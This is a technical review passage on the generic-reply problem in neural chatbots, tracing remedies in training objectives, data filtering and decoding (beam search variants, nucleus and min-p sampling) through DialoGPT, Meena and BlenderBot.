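Jiang and de Rijke's evidence of overconfidence was two graphs for a single message about recognising the brilliance in everyone, one from a model with attention and one from a model without. The graphs showed the ten highest word probabilities at each position in the reply, and in both, the top probability tended to rise as the reply went on. But a high probability can be accurate, since "know" is very likely after "I don't" in human conversation too. A model is overconfident if its predictions are right less often than their probabilities imply, for example if words given a probability of 90% are right only 70% of the time, and Jiang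 and de Rijke did not check this.

In a later experiment by Margaret Li and colleagues, sampled replies used common and rare words almost exactly as often as people do. If overconfidence were the main cause of generic replies, sampled replies should also be too generic. The experiment used a different model, which could still have been overconfident about particular messages, but it had not learned to overuse common words in general.

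Jiang and de Rijke proposed two remedies without testing them. A confidence penalty changes the loss for a real word y to

−log p(y) − βH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word and β sets the strength of the penalty. Spreading probability over more words raises the entropy and lowers the loss. The other remedy, label smoothing, trains the model to give the real word slightly less than 100% and to divide the rest evenly among all the other words.

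Jiang and colleagues tried the confidence penalty a year later. Extra training with the penalty gave a distinct-2 of 15.6% on subtitles and 18.2% on Twitter, compared with 14.2% and 17.5% for the same training without it. Adding 1/H(p) to the loss instead gave 18.6% and 18.7%. The gains on Twitter were small in both cases.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing with greedy decoding. Distinct-2 fell from 9.4% to 8.8% on DailyDialog but rose from 9.9% to 13.1% on subtitles. They thought a fixed amount of smoothing was too crude. In their adaptive version, the target probability for the real word depends on how confident the model already is, and a small extra network uses the words on both sides to divide the remaining probability among the other words. Distinct-2 then reached 23.5% on DailyDialog and 22.9%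 on subtitles. Judges preferred the new replies to those from ordinary training by 17 percentage points on DailyDialog and by 6 points on subtitles, though the subtitles result was not statistically significant.

These results turned out to have a serious flaw, because some of the test examples also appeared in the training data. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (Wen, Luo and Mou, 2022) found that this was true of 23% of the test examples in DailyDialog and 34% of those in the subtitle collection that Wang and colleagues had used. A model can do well on such examples by memorising them. One model answered "Nice to see you, Patrick" with "Bob! I hear your team won the match", exactly as in the data, although nothing in the message indicates that the speaker is called Bob.

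Wen and colleagues removed the overlap and trained the systems again. On DailyDialog, the adaptive method now had a distinct-2 of 27.0%, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary Transformer, but its BLEU was slightly lower. On subtitles, it was slightly better on both measures. Most of the original advantage had disappeared. The human preferences are also in doubt, because the judges saw replies to the overlapping test messages, and a memorised human reply will usually seem informative.

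### How models rank their own training replies

Khayrallah and Sedoc described the problem in terms of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (1975), under which speakers should give enough information (quantity), be truthful (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). If someone asks what colour grass is, the answer "Grass is purple" breaks the maxim of quality, and "I like pizza" breaks the maxim of relation. "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity if the speaker could have given a better answer.

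Khayrallah and Sedoc reasoned that a model should at least rank the replies it has learned from above "I don't know." To measure whether it does, they proposed a score called Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ). For each message in the training data, they calculated the model's average log-probability per word, or part of a word, for the real reply and for "I don't know." RUQ is the share of messages for which the real reply gets the higher average. Unlike distinct-n, it doesn't depend on how the program picks its replies.

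They tested Transformers trained on DailyDialog, with and without Csaky and colleagues' entropy filter, which removes replies that follow too many different messages. The baseline used settings from a benchmark for translating languages with little training data. They then tried many combinations of vocabulary size, learning rate and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They chose the combination whose replies scored best on METEOR, a measure similar to BLEU, when compared with several human replies.

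| Model | RUQ, training data | RUQ, test data | METEOR | Fluency | Coherence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5% | 12.2% | 12.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Baseline, filtered data | 37.9% | 15.5% | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 17.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Tuned, filtered data | 89.2% | 30.7% | 17.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Human replies | – | – | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

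The last three columns are crowd workers' average ratings, out of five, for replies to 100 messages. The baseline ranked "I don't know" above the real reply for 71.5% of its own training messages. Filtering reduced that share slightly, and tuning reduced it almost to zero.

Both tuned models had dropout turned off, while the baselines had it at 0.4. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise examples. The tuned model without filtering also used more label smoothing, but the one with filtering didn't, so dropout is the more likely explanation for the tuned models' results. Khayrallah and Sedoc had worried that their model was overfitting to "I don't know", but the tuned settings suggest that it hadn't fitted the other replies closely enough.

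Memorising the training replies helps much less with new messages. On the test data, the tuned model still ranked "I don't know" above the real reply 64.3% of the time. This result is probably too favourable, because Wen and colleagues found that the test data overlapped with the training data. If 23% of the test examples were repeats, and each model did as well on them as on its training data, then the share of new examples on which the model ranked the real reply higher rose from about 7% before tuning to about 18% after.

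People noticed little difference. The average rating for interest rose from 2.6 to 2.7, and for coherence from 3.5 to 3.8. In a direct comparison on 480 messages, judges preferred the tuned model in 36.5% of cases and the baseline in 36.3%.

### The case against the data and the objective

The tuned model learned from the same conversations as the baseline, with the same basic objective, so neither the data nor the objective forces a model to rank "I don't know" above the replies it has learned from. Most messages in DailyDialog occur only once, with a single reply, and maximum likelihood favours giving that reply all the probability. The baseline was far from doing this, so its low score on the training data reflects poor fitting more than a wrong objective.

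The old explanations still hold for new messages. A model can't memorise a reply it has never seen, so it has to spread its probability over everything that might reasonably follow. Even a perfect model could then get a low RUQ score. Suppose that people answer a message with "I don't know" 5% of the time, and that the actual reply was one of a million equally likely ten-word sentences. Counting the full stop and the end marker, "I don't know" has five parts and an average log-probability of about −0.6. The actual reply, counting its end marker, averages about −1.3, so the model ranks it below "I don't know". Khayrallah and Sedoc regarded such a ranking as a fundamental fault that should be corrected before decoding. They had a good case for training messages, but the ranking may be correct for new ones.

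The human ratings suggest that the data also contributed to generic replies. Among the tuned models, filtering the data raised the interest rating from 2.7 to 3.3, a much larger gain than tuning alone produced. Filtering also lowered the coherence rating from 3.8 to 3.1.

The result casts more doubt on earlier comparisons. Filtering raised the METEOR score by 0.5 points, while tuning raised it by 5.1, and after tuning the filtered model scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one. A new loss or filter can look effective because the ordinary model it is compared with was badly trained. Jiang and colleagues' subtitle model had improved a lot from longer training alone, and Wu and colleagues' ordinary model had a suspiciously high perplexity. To show that a remedy works, researchers would have to tune the ordinary model as carefully as the new one.

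The four groups mainly varied the data, the loss and the settings of the network. Only Wu's group changed the decoding, by using mutual information. Wei's, Wu's and Khayrallah's groups all used beam search, and Jiang and de Rijke followed the most probable word at each position. None of the four compared a model's most probable replies with samples from the same model.

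## Choosing a reply from the model's probabilities, 2016 to 2020

Decoding researchers mostly kept the trained model unchanged and changed how the program picks a reply from it. Their experiments therefore test the third suspected cause more directly than experiments with a new loss or cleaner data. At first they tried to improve beam search. From 2019, other groups argued that programs should not search for the most probable output.

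### Making beam search return different replies

Ordinary beam search fills its list with nearly identical replies because continuations of one probable beginning can take every place. Suppose a beam of size two holds the partial replies "I" and "My". The table shows made-up log-probabilities for their best continuations.

| Partial reply | Log-probability | Rank among continuations of the same beginning | Score with penalty |
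|---|---|---|---|
| I don't | −1.5 | 1 | −2.0 |
| I am | −1.9 | 2 | −2.9 |
| My name | −2.2 | 1 | −2.7 |
| My wife | −2.9 | 2 | −3.9 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "I don't" and "I am". Li and colleagues' 2016 method subtracts γ times each candidate's rank from its score. With γ set to 0.5, it keeps "I don't" and "My name". Its gains in BLEU were modest, as the section on mutual information described. In a further version, a small network set γ separately for each message. Judges preferred that version to ordinary beam search by 62% to 16%, but they were again instructed to favour specific replies.

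Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divided the beam into groups that take turns. At each position, the first group searches as usual. Every later group uses the score

log p(partial output) + λ × (difference from the earlier groups' outputs)

The simplest version subtracts λ from a word's log-probability for each time an earlier group has chosen that word at the same position. If λ is 0.5 and two groups have begun with "I", the log-probability of "I" as the third group's first word falls by 1. Values of λ from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks, while much larger values produced bad grammar.

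Vijayakumar and colleagues tested the method on image captions, translation and questions about images, but not on conversation. They reported better results than with ordinary beam search or the rank penalty. One of their main measures was the quality of the best output in the list, but a good reply in the list helps a chatbot only if it can select it.

Shao, Gouws and colleagues (2017), in *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, put random choice inside the search. Their program holds two partial replies and draws ten possible next words for each, according to the model's probabilities. It then draws two of the twenty results in the same way. After ten words it stops and scores each candidate segment:

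p(segment | message, reply so far) / Σ p(segment | other message, reply so far)

The sum covers 15 randomly chosen messages. This is nearly the same ratio that mutual-information scoring uses, but the program applies it every ten words, so it can reject a dull opening before generating the rest.

A third of the new system's replies were longer than 100 characters, and ratings held up for longer replies. The baseline, beam search with a bonus for length, produced almost no replies that long, and its ratings fell sharply with length. Ordinary beam search was better for short replies, so Shao and colleagues combined the two methods. On 200 messages, raters preferred the combination to the baseline by 103 to 77, with 20 ties. Shao and colleagues called this a significant win, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. They had also trained the new model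 differently, on ten-word pieces of replies, so the decoding method may not explain all of the improvement.

### Adding topic and meaning to the score

Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, kept beam search but changed what it looks for:

log p(reply | message) + α × (similarity of topic) + β × (similarity of meaning)

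The topic term uses a topic model that separates subject words from grammatical ones such as "the" and "do". The program averages the topics of each sentence's words, giving more weight to likely subject words, and compares the reply's average with the message's. The meaning term compares the averages of the two sentences' word embeddings, with common words counting less. "I don't know" contains almost no subject words, so it gains little from either term. Both terms are simple enough for the program to update after every word.

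Baheti and colleagues trained their model on 23 million subtitle pairs and tested it on 1,000 exchanges from film scripts. Crowd workers judged whether each reply was plausible and whether it added new information.

| Replies | Plausible | Adds information | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information reranking | 45.9% | 43.4% | 0.197 |
| Topic words as input (after Xing and colleagues) | 46.1% | 38.1% | 0.095 |
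| Topic and meaning terms, with reranking | 44.8% | 53.3% | 0.465 |
| Human | 56.7% | 63.6% | 0.602 |

The new terms made replies considerably more informative, and the small drop in plausibility was not statistically significant. When someone said "here's your jacket!", the reply with ordinary reranking was "i don't want it!" and the reply with the new terms was "you can stick your shirt in it!" Reranking with a beam of 200 was still necessary. With a beam of ten and no reranking, only 35.4% of replies were plausible.

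### How much the search method matters

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018), Kulikov, Miller and colleagues trained a single model on PersonaChat and had people talk to it under three search methods: greedy decoding, beam search with a beam of five, and iterative beam search, which repeats the search while excluding partial replies close to those already explored. They collected about 50 conversations per method and adjusted the ratings for how generous each rater was.

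| Replies | Average log-probability | Rating (1 to 4) | Exchanges marked good | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −9.7 | 2.30 | 45% | 0.61 |
| Beam search | −7.3 | 2.70 | 58% | 0.69 |
| Iterative beam search | −6.0 | 2.67 | 58% | 0.68 |
| Human | −43.0 | 3.37 | 76% | 0.85 |

Kulikov and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding, then the usual choice, was clearly worse. The ratings alone don't establish this, because each has an uncertainty of about 0.25 and the unadjusted averages for greedy and beam search were 2.56 and 2.67. The share of good exchanges is stronger evidence. But the two beam methods also had a length penalty and a rule against repeating a phrase within a reply. Greedy decoding had neither, and one of its published replies was "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking."

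Iterative search found a much more varied set of candidates than ordinary beam search, with a distinct-2 of 0.41 compared with 0.12. But most of that variety disappeared when the program chose the most probable candidate.

### Turning specificity up and down

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues asked what level of specificity people prefer in a chatbot. They also used PersonaChat, with a beam size of 20. During the search, their program multiplies each word's rarity by a weight and adds the result to the word's log-probability. Rarity is log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain the word. The weight can be positive, to favour rare words, or negative, to favour common ones.

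For example, when someone says they are studying law, a weight of 0 gives the reply "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 adds a question about how long they have been studying. A weight of 7 gives "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of −5 gives just "Oh".

More than 100 crowd workers had a six-turn conversation with each version and rated it from one to four. All the weighted versions in the table also had a penalty for repeating earlier turns.

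| Version | Average word rarity | Engaging | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no controls | 0.166 | 2.29 | 3.35 |
| Weight −10 | 0.111 | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| Weight −4 | 0.150 | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| Weight 0 | 0.177 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Weight 4 | 0.212 | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| Weight 6 | 0.255 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| Weight 8 | 0.404 | 2.39 | 2.87 |
| Human | 0.212 | 3.04 | 3.68 |

People liked the chatbot best when its words were about as rare as those in human replies, but it scored only 0.14 higher than with a weight of 0, and each score has an uncertainty of about 0.12. See and colleagues also trained a model that takes the desired level of rarity as an input. Its scores showed no clear trend, and the most generic setting reached 2.93.

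Repetition mattered much more. Without controls, 47% of the two-word sequences in the chatbot's turns had occurred in its earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. Penalising this repetition raised the engagement score from 2.29 to 2.82. A version with stricter rules against repetition, and no control over specificity, scored 2.97. A single dull reply may therefore bother people less than getting the same one again, and tests of isolated replies can't measure the effect of repetition.

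People did notice specificity when asked about it directly. When crowd workers compared two conversations, they found the chatbot with a weight of 4 more interesting than the one with a weight of 0 in 75.5% of cases. With a weight of 6, the figure was 84.1%.

See and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the advantage of beam search over greedy decoding. When neither method had a rule against repetition, the two scored 2.29 and 2.24.

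### When the most probable output is empty

All these methods still relied mainly on the model's probability to identify a good reply. Translation researchers then found that this approach could fail completely. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) described a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so once the program has one complete translation, it can discard every partial one that is already less probable.

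They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German:

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable output.

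A long translation is improbable because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words and its end marker. If each of 20 words and the end marker has a probability of 50%, the whole translation has a probability of about one in two million. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone, so it is more probable than the 20-word translation if the end marker has a probability above one in two million at the first position.

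Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious failure of the model, and a perfect model of clean translations would never allow an empty one. But the error in the probabilities is tiny in this example. Sampling would return an empty translation about once in two million attempts, while exact search would return one every time.

Short generic replies have the same advantage over long specific ones. But a model can favor "I don't know" without being in error, because people do say it.

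### Human text is not the most probable text

Kulikov and colleagues' model gave human replies a far lower log-probability (−43.0) than its own (−6.0 at most). They took this as a sign that the model needed improving, although the human replies may also have scored lower because they were longer. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) removed the effect of length by measuring perplexity per word or part of a word. They had GPT-2 Large, a language model with 762 million weights, continue 5,000 passages from the web, and computed the probability the model gave each continuation.

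Human text had a perplexity of 12.4 and beam-search text had a perplexity of 1.5, so the model gave each word a typical probability of 8% in human text and 68% in beam-search text. The beam-search text was also repetitive, partly because each repetition of a phrase made the model more likely to repeat it again. With a beam of 64 or more, the most probable continuation the search found was to end the text immediately.

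Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid saying what is obvious, as Grice's maxims require. That may be part of the reason, but a gap in probability would exist even if people had no such intention. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, yet a typical sequence has about forty tails. Even a perfect model of the coin would assign typical sequences a much lower probability than the all-heads sequence.

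Eikema and Aziz drew the same distinction for translation in 2020. They argued that the known faults were stronger evidence against choosing the most probable output than against the model or maximum-likelihood training. Even the most probable translations had so little probability that choosing the top one was "essentially arbitrary". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but examines what makes the most probable outputs bad and whether searching for them can still be useful.

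Eikema and Aziz recommended rules that take all the probabilities into account, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding. In a common version, the program samples many outputs and picks the one most similar to the others on average. This suits translation, where good outputs resemble one another. In conversation it could bring back generic replies, because copies of "I don't know" match each other while specific replies mostly differ.

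### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Sampling from all the probabilities was not good enough either. GPT-2's sampled text had a perplexity of 22.7, almost twice that of human text. The two would have been about equal if the model's probabilities had been right, so the gap is evidence of a fault in the model itself. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of words whose probabilities are each tiny but add up to too much. Common and rare words appeared in the samples in roughly human proportions overall, but the rare ones turned up in the wrong places.

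The solution is to cut off the tail before sampling. Top-k sampling, already popular by then, keeps the k most probable words. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose total probability reaches a chosen value p. Both methods then divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose that someone asks "What are you doing tonight?", the reply so far is "I'm", and the model allows only five next words:

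| Next word | Model | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| going | 40% | 61.5% | 47.1% |
| not | 25% | 38.5% | 29.4% |
| staying | 20% | 0 | 23.5% |
| cooking | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps "going" and "not", which together have 65% of the probability, and divides each word's probability by 0.65. Nucleus sampling requires at least 80%, so it also keeps "staying", which brings the total to 85%, and divides by 0.85.

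Top-k and nucleus sampling differ, for example, when the model is nearly certain of the next word. After "I don't know what you're talking", it might give "about" a probability of 95%, "to" 2% and three other words 1% each. Top-k with k set to 2 still allows "to", while the nucleus contains only "about". A fixed k is too large in places like this, which lets in unsuitable words, and too small in others, which makes the text bland.

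Holtzman and colleagues combined human ratings with the model's probabilities into a single score for how hard generated text is to tell from human text, where 1 is best:

| Method | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | – |
| Sampling from all words | 22.7 | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling did best, but top-k with a large k came close. The measure gives low scores to any method that makes some words impossible, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed a little of the full distribution back in for this test, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

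Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for cutting off the tail, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023). They proved that discarding words below some probability can guarantee that every remaining word could occur there, though a simple threshold also discards some possible words. Their method can identify certain improbable words as safe, and it did better than thresholds when decoding was close to greedy.

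### The costs of sampling

A small chance of choosing a bad word at each step adds up over a whole reply. If each word has a 2% chance of being unsuitable, a 20-word reply has a 33% chance of containing at least one unsuitable word. Shao and colleagues gave this buildup of risk as their reason for not sampling word by word. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the model's full vocabulary, one result was an article about stranded whales that mentions a migration of "umidauda", apparently an invented bird.

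Random draws can also contradict each other. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 20 home towns for the person replying. If a user asks twice, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the two answers will differ 95% of the time.

Li, Galley and colleagues had objected in 2015 that sampling merely adds noise to an inadequate objective. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) similarly argues that a new decoding method does not fix the fault in training. It also reports that sampling gave poor text in tasks where the input largely determines the output, but conversation is not such a task.

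The objection is partly right, because sampling can't make a chatbot less evasive than the people it learned from. But sampling follows the model's estimate of what people say, so its choices are more than noise.

Excluding the least likely words brings back some of the blandness. In the five-word example, top-k raised the chance of "going" from 40% to 61.5%. With k set to 40, GPT-2's text was much more predictable than human text. Developers were still divided in 2020, when Google's chatbot Meena used sampling and Facebook's BlenderBot used beam search with a minimum reply length.

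### Min-p sampling and the dispute of 2025

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), sets the cut-off as a fraction of the most probable word's probability. If that word has a probability of 40% and the fraction is 0.2, the program discards every word below 8%. In the five-word example, this removes only "purple". When the model is nearly certain, the cut-off rises and few words remain.

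Its inventors designed min-p especially for high temperatures. Temperature is a setting t that controls how often sampling picks unlikely words, by raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "going" falls from 40% to 30% and that of "purple" rises from 5% to 11%. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other methods, and their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

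Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that it didn't support these claims. Participants in the original human study had rated min-p, nucleus sampling and ordinary sampling, but the original paper left out the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each of the other two methods for quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons, and in only one after they corrected for multiple comparisons. More participants said they preferred ordinary sampling than said they preferred min-p.

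Min-p's average was still higher in all twelve comparisons, so the data don't rule out a difference, but they don't support the original claim that min-p was consistently better. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with longer texts and different settings. They also applied the temperature before the cut-off instead of after it. This can matter a lot. In the five-word example at a temperature of 2, "purple" would now survive because the cut-off falls to 6%. In the second study, min-p led only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

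Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the methods on school mathematics problems. When they tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others, though with a different prompt format it did better for two of twelve models. Min-p may still be useful to someone who wants a high temperature, but neither side tested whether it makes a chatbot's replies less generic.

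## Larger models and the measurement of specificity, 2019 to 2022

From 2019, companies built chatbots from much larger networks and trained them on far more conversation than anyone had used in 2015. The new chatbots gave fewer generic replies. But the companies also filtered the data more strictly, changed the decoding and added fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected collection), so greater size is only one possible explanation for the improvement.

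### DialoGPT

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adapted the language model GPT-2 to conversation. They trained it on 147 million conversations from 2005 to 2017 on the discussion site Reddit. Comments there form trees, and the researchers treated each path from an opening post to a final reply as one conversation. The models had 117, 345 or 762 million weights. Some started from GPT-2's weights, so they had already learned from a large collection of web pages in an earlier, general stage called pretraining.

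The Microsoft team also filtered out replies made up almost entirely of very common phrases, deleting a reply if 90% of its three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times. This removed only about 1% of the data, but even a small share of generic replies can matter when the specific ones are all different.

One version applied mutual-information reranking to 16 replies drawn by top-k sampling. Crowd workers then compared replies to 2,000 Reddit messages, with three people judging each pair. This table shows which reply they found more informative when the ordinary 345-million-weight model, whose distinct-2 was 26.3%, competed with other systems:

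| Compared with | Ordinary model preferred | Other preferred | Distinct-2 of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Microsoft chatbot, trained on Twitter | 77% | 19% | 18.8% |
| 762 million weights | 48% | 47% | 29.9% |
| Beam search | 54% | 40% | 48.7% |
| Sampling and reranking | 41% | 54% | 45.6% |
| People | 45% | 51% | 63.0% |

DialoGPT easily beat the older sequence-to-sequence chatbot, but the two differed in size, design and data. More than doubling DialoGPT's size made no significant difference, while changing the decoding method did. Beam search gave the most varied replies of the DialoGPT versions compared, but judges found them less informative.

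Judges even preferred the reranked replies to human ones, by 50% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that many of the real replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know. Part of the gain from reranking may have come from sampling, because the ordinary model apparently used greedy decoding.

The team also tried training the model directly to give replies from which the message could be predicted. The model soon learned to repeat the message word for word, the extreme case that Khayrallah and Sedoc described a year later.

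### Sensible and specific

Google's chatbot Meena was larger still, with 2.6 billion weights. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They wanted a human rating that a chatbot couldn't score well on by being evasive, so they asked crowd workers two questions about each reply.

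The first question was whether the reply made sense in context. Workers were told to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they also judged whether it was specific to the context; if it didn't, it automatically counted as not specific. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

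The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages. To show why both were needed, Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. None of its replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

Those scores come from a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. In a separate test, people chatted freely with each system for at least 14 turns:

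| System | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce (Microsoft's Chinese chatbot) | 45% | 17% | 31% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| Mitsuku (hand-written rules) | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| Meena, first version | – | – | 72% |
| Meena, final version | – | – | 79% |
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |

Meena's lead is large, though some of its rivals were at a disadvantage. Google tested DialoGPT without the reranking that judges had preferred, because Microsoft hadn't released the second model that reranking needs. Volunteers shared an account when they talked to XiaoIce, which disrupted its record of the user.

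About a quarter of people's replies weren't specific, so a perfect specificity score would not be human-like. Workers also agreed less often about whether a reply was specific (66%) than about whether it made sense (76%).

Workers rate each reply separately, so the SSA can miss a repetitive style. In one of the randomly chosen conversations that Google published, a user talks about fishing, and five consecutive replies from Meena consist of "Cool!" and a question. Most of the questions are about fish or fishing, so they could count as specific, but the pattern would fit almost any hobby.

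### Twenty samples and a filter

Meena samples 20 complete replies and returns the most probable one, a method that Adiwardana and colleagues called sample-and-rank. When the model was asked "Why do you like the ocean?", sampling produced replies about snorkelling, marine biology and growing up in a desert. Beam search produced ten replies that were near-copies of either "Why don't you like the ocean?" or "I don't like the ocean, I love it."

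Ranking sampled replies by probability could bring generic replies back. In the earlier example, "I don't know" had a probability of 5% and each specific reply had 2%. The chance that 20 samples include "I don't know" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and ranking would select it whenever it appeared. Drawing more samples therefore makes the method less like plain sampling and more like a search for the most probable reply.

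Drawing 20 samples instead of one raised the SSA by about 10 points. Ranking probably helped by rejecting replies that contained a badly chosen word. With 400 samples, replies made less sense than with 20 and were hardly more specific.

The training data may explain why ranking didn't make Meena evasive. Google removed every message that occurred more than 100 times, along with all the replies below it. In a collection this large, that rule almost certainly deleted "I don't know" as a complete message, though it would have left longer sentences containing the phrase.

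### What perplexity predicted

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and the type of Transformer, but used the same decoding for all of them. Versions with lower perplexity gave more sensible and more specific replies. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions in free conversation, and 94% of the variation in specificity on the fixed set.

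This is strong evidence against one form of the claim that likelihood was the wrong objective. If maximising likelihood made models give generic replies, the versions that maximised it best should have given the most generic ones, but they gave the most specific. A model that predicts real replies better has to distinguish more finely between messages, and this gives specific replies a larger share of the probability.

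However, the finding depends on how the program picks a reply. The beam-search replies about the ocean came from a model with a perplexity of 10.2, the lowest that Google reached. Serban and colleagues' best HRED model had likewise given mostly generic replies under beam search. Google also raised Meena's SSA without changing its perplexity. Top-k sampling raised the score from 72% to 74%, and a rule that rejected replies resembling earlier turns raised it to 79%. About a third of the conversations with the first version had contained such repetition towards the end.

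The correlation also doesn't address Vinyals and Le's original complaint that people have aims beyond the next sentence, because SSA doesn't measure whether a conversation achieves anything. And since every version of Meena was trained by maximum likelihood, the experiment couldn't show whether a different objective would have worked better.

### BlenderBot's minimum length

Facebook tested the ingredients more directly with BlenderBot, by removing some of them one at a time. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pretrained models with 2.7 and 9.4 billion weights on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, and used an existing model with 90 million. They then fine-tuned the models on PersonaChat, Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, and a fourth dataset that mixed the styles of the other three.

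The program used beam search with a beam of ten, but it couldn't choose the end marker until the reply had at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words). This ruled out "I don't know" as a complete reply and removed the advantage beam search gives to very short replies. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 for people.

In an early test, crowd workers read conversations in which a model talked to itself and chose which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. They preferred the version with a minimum reply length to the one without it by 83% to 17%. A minimum of only five tokens, however, had almost no effect. Sampling methods did about as well as the best beam search.

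Roller and colleagues then collected conversations between people and several versions of the chatbot. Other workers compared these with published conversations from Google's tests, either between a person and Meena or between two people:

| BlenderBot version | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights, all ingredients | 75% | 49% |
| 9.4 billion weights, all ingredients | 67% | 45% |
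| 90 million weights, all ingredients | 61% | 42% |
| 2.7 billion weights, no fine-tuning | 53% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion weights, no minimum length | 50% | 21% |

When the chatbot was compared with people, removing the minimum length lowered its score by 28 percentage points, and removing the fine-tuning lowered it by 13. Using a model with a thirtieth of the weights lowered it by only 7. In a direct comparison of self-chats, workers preferred the 2.7-billion model to the small one by 57% to 43%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

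Facebook's largest model had a lower perplexity than its middle one (12.2 compared with 13.3 on Reddit), but workers found the middle model more engaging in 56% of direct comparisons. Google had found a close relationship between perplexity and quality within one family of models. That relationship didn't hold here, although Facebook asked workers a different question than Google had.

Roller and colleagues wrote that the "I don't know" problem remained, despite the score of 49% against people. The minimum length had replaced short stock replies with longer ones. In 100 conversations, their best model used the words "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human turns. It used "lot of fun" 39 times, compared with none in the human turns. Roller and colleagues wrote that the test couldn't detect the problem well because each conversation was short and workers judged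 it separately.

Unlikelihood training reduced the overused phrases. "Do you have" fell to 60 uses and "lot of fun" to 18. Workers didn't find the resulting model more engaging, but when they judged which speaker sounded more human, they chose it over Meena by 70% to 30%, the highest score of any version.

### Real users and short messages

Most of these tests relied on paid workers or company volunteers who had agreed to keep a conversation going. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal talked to members of the public in the Alexa Prize, a competition that connects users of Amazon's voice assistant to a university's chatbot. The Stanford AI Lab describes these conditions as much messier, with background noise, other people talking and users with very different expectations.

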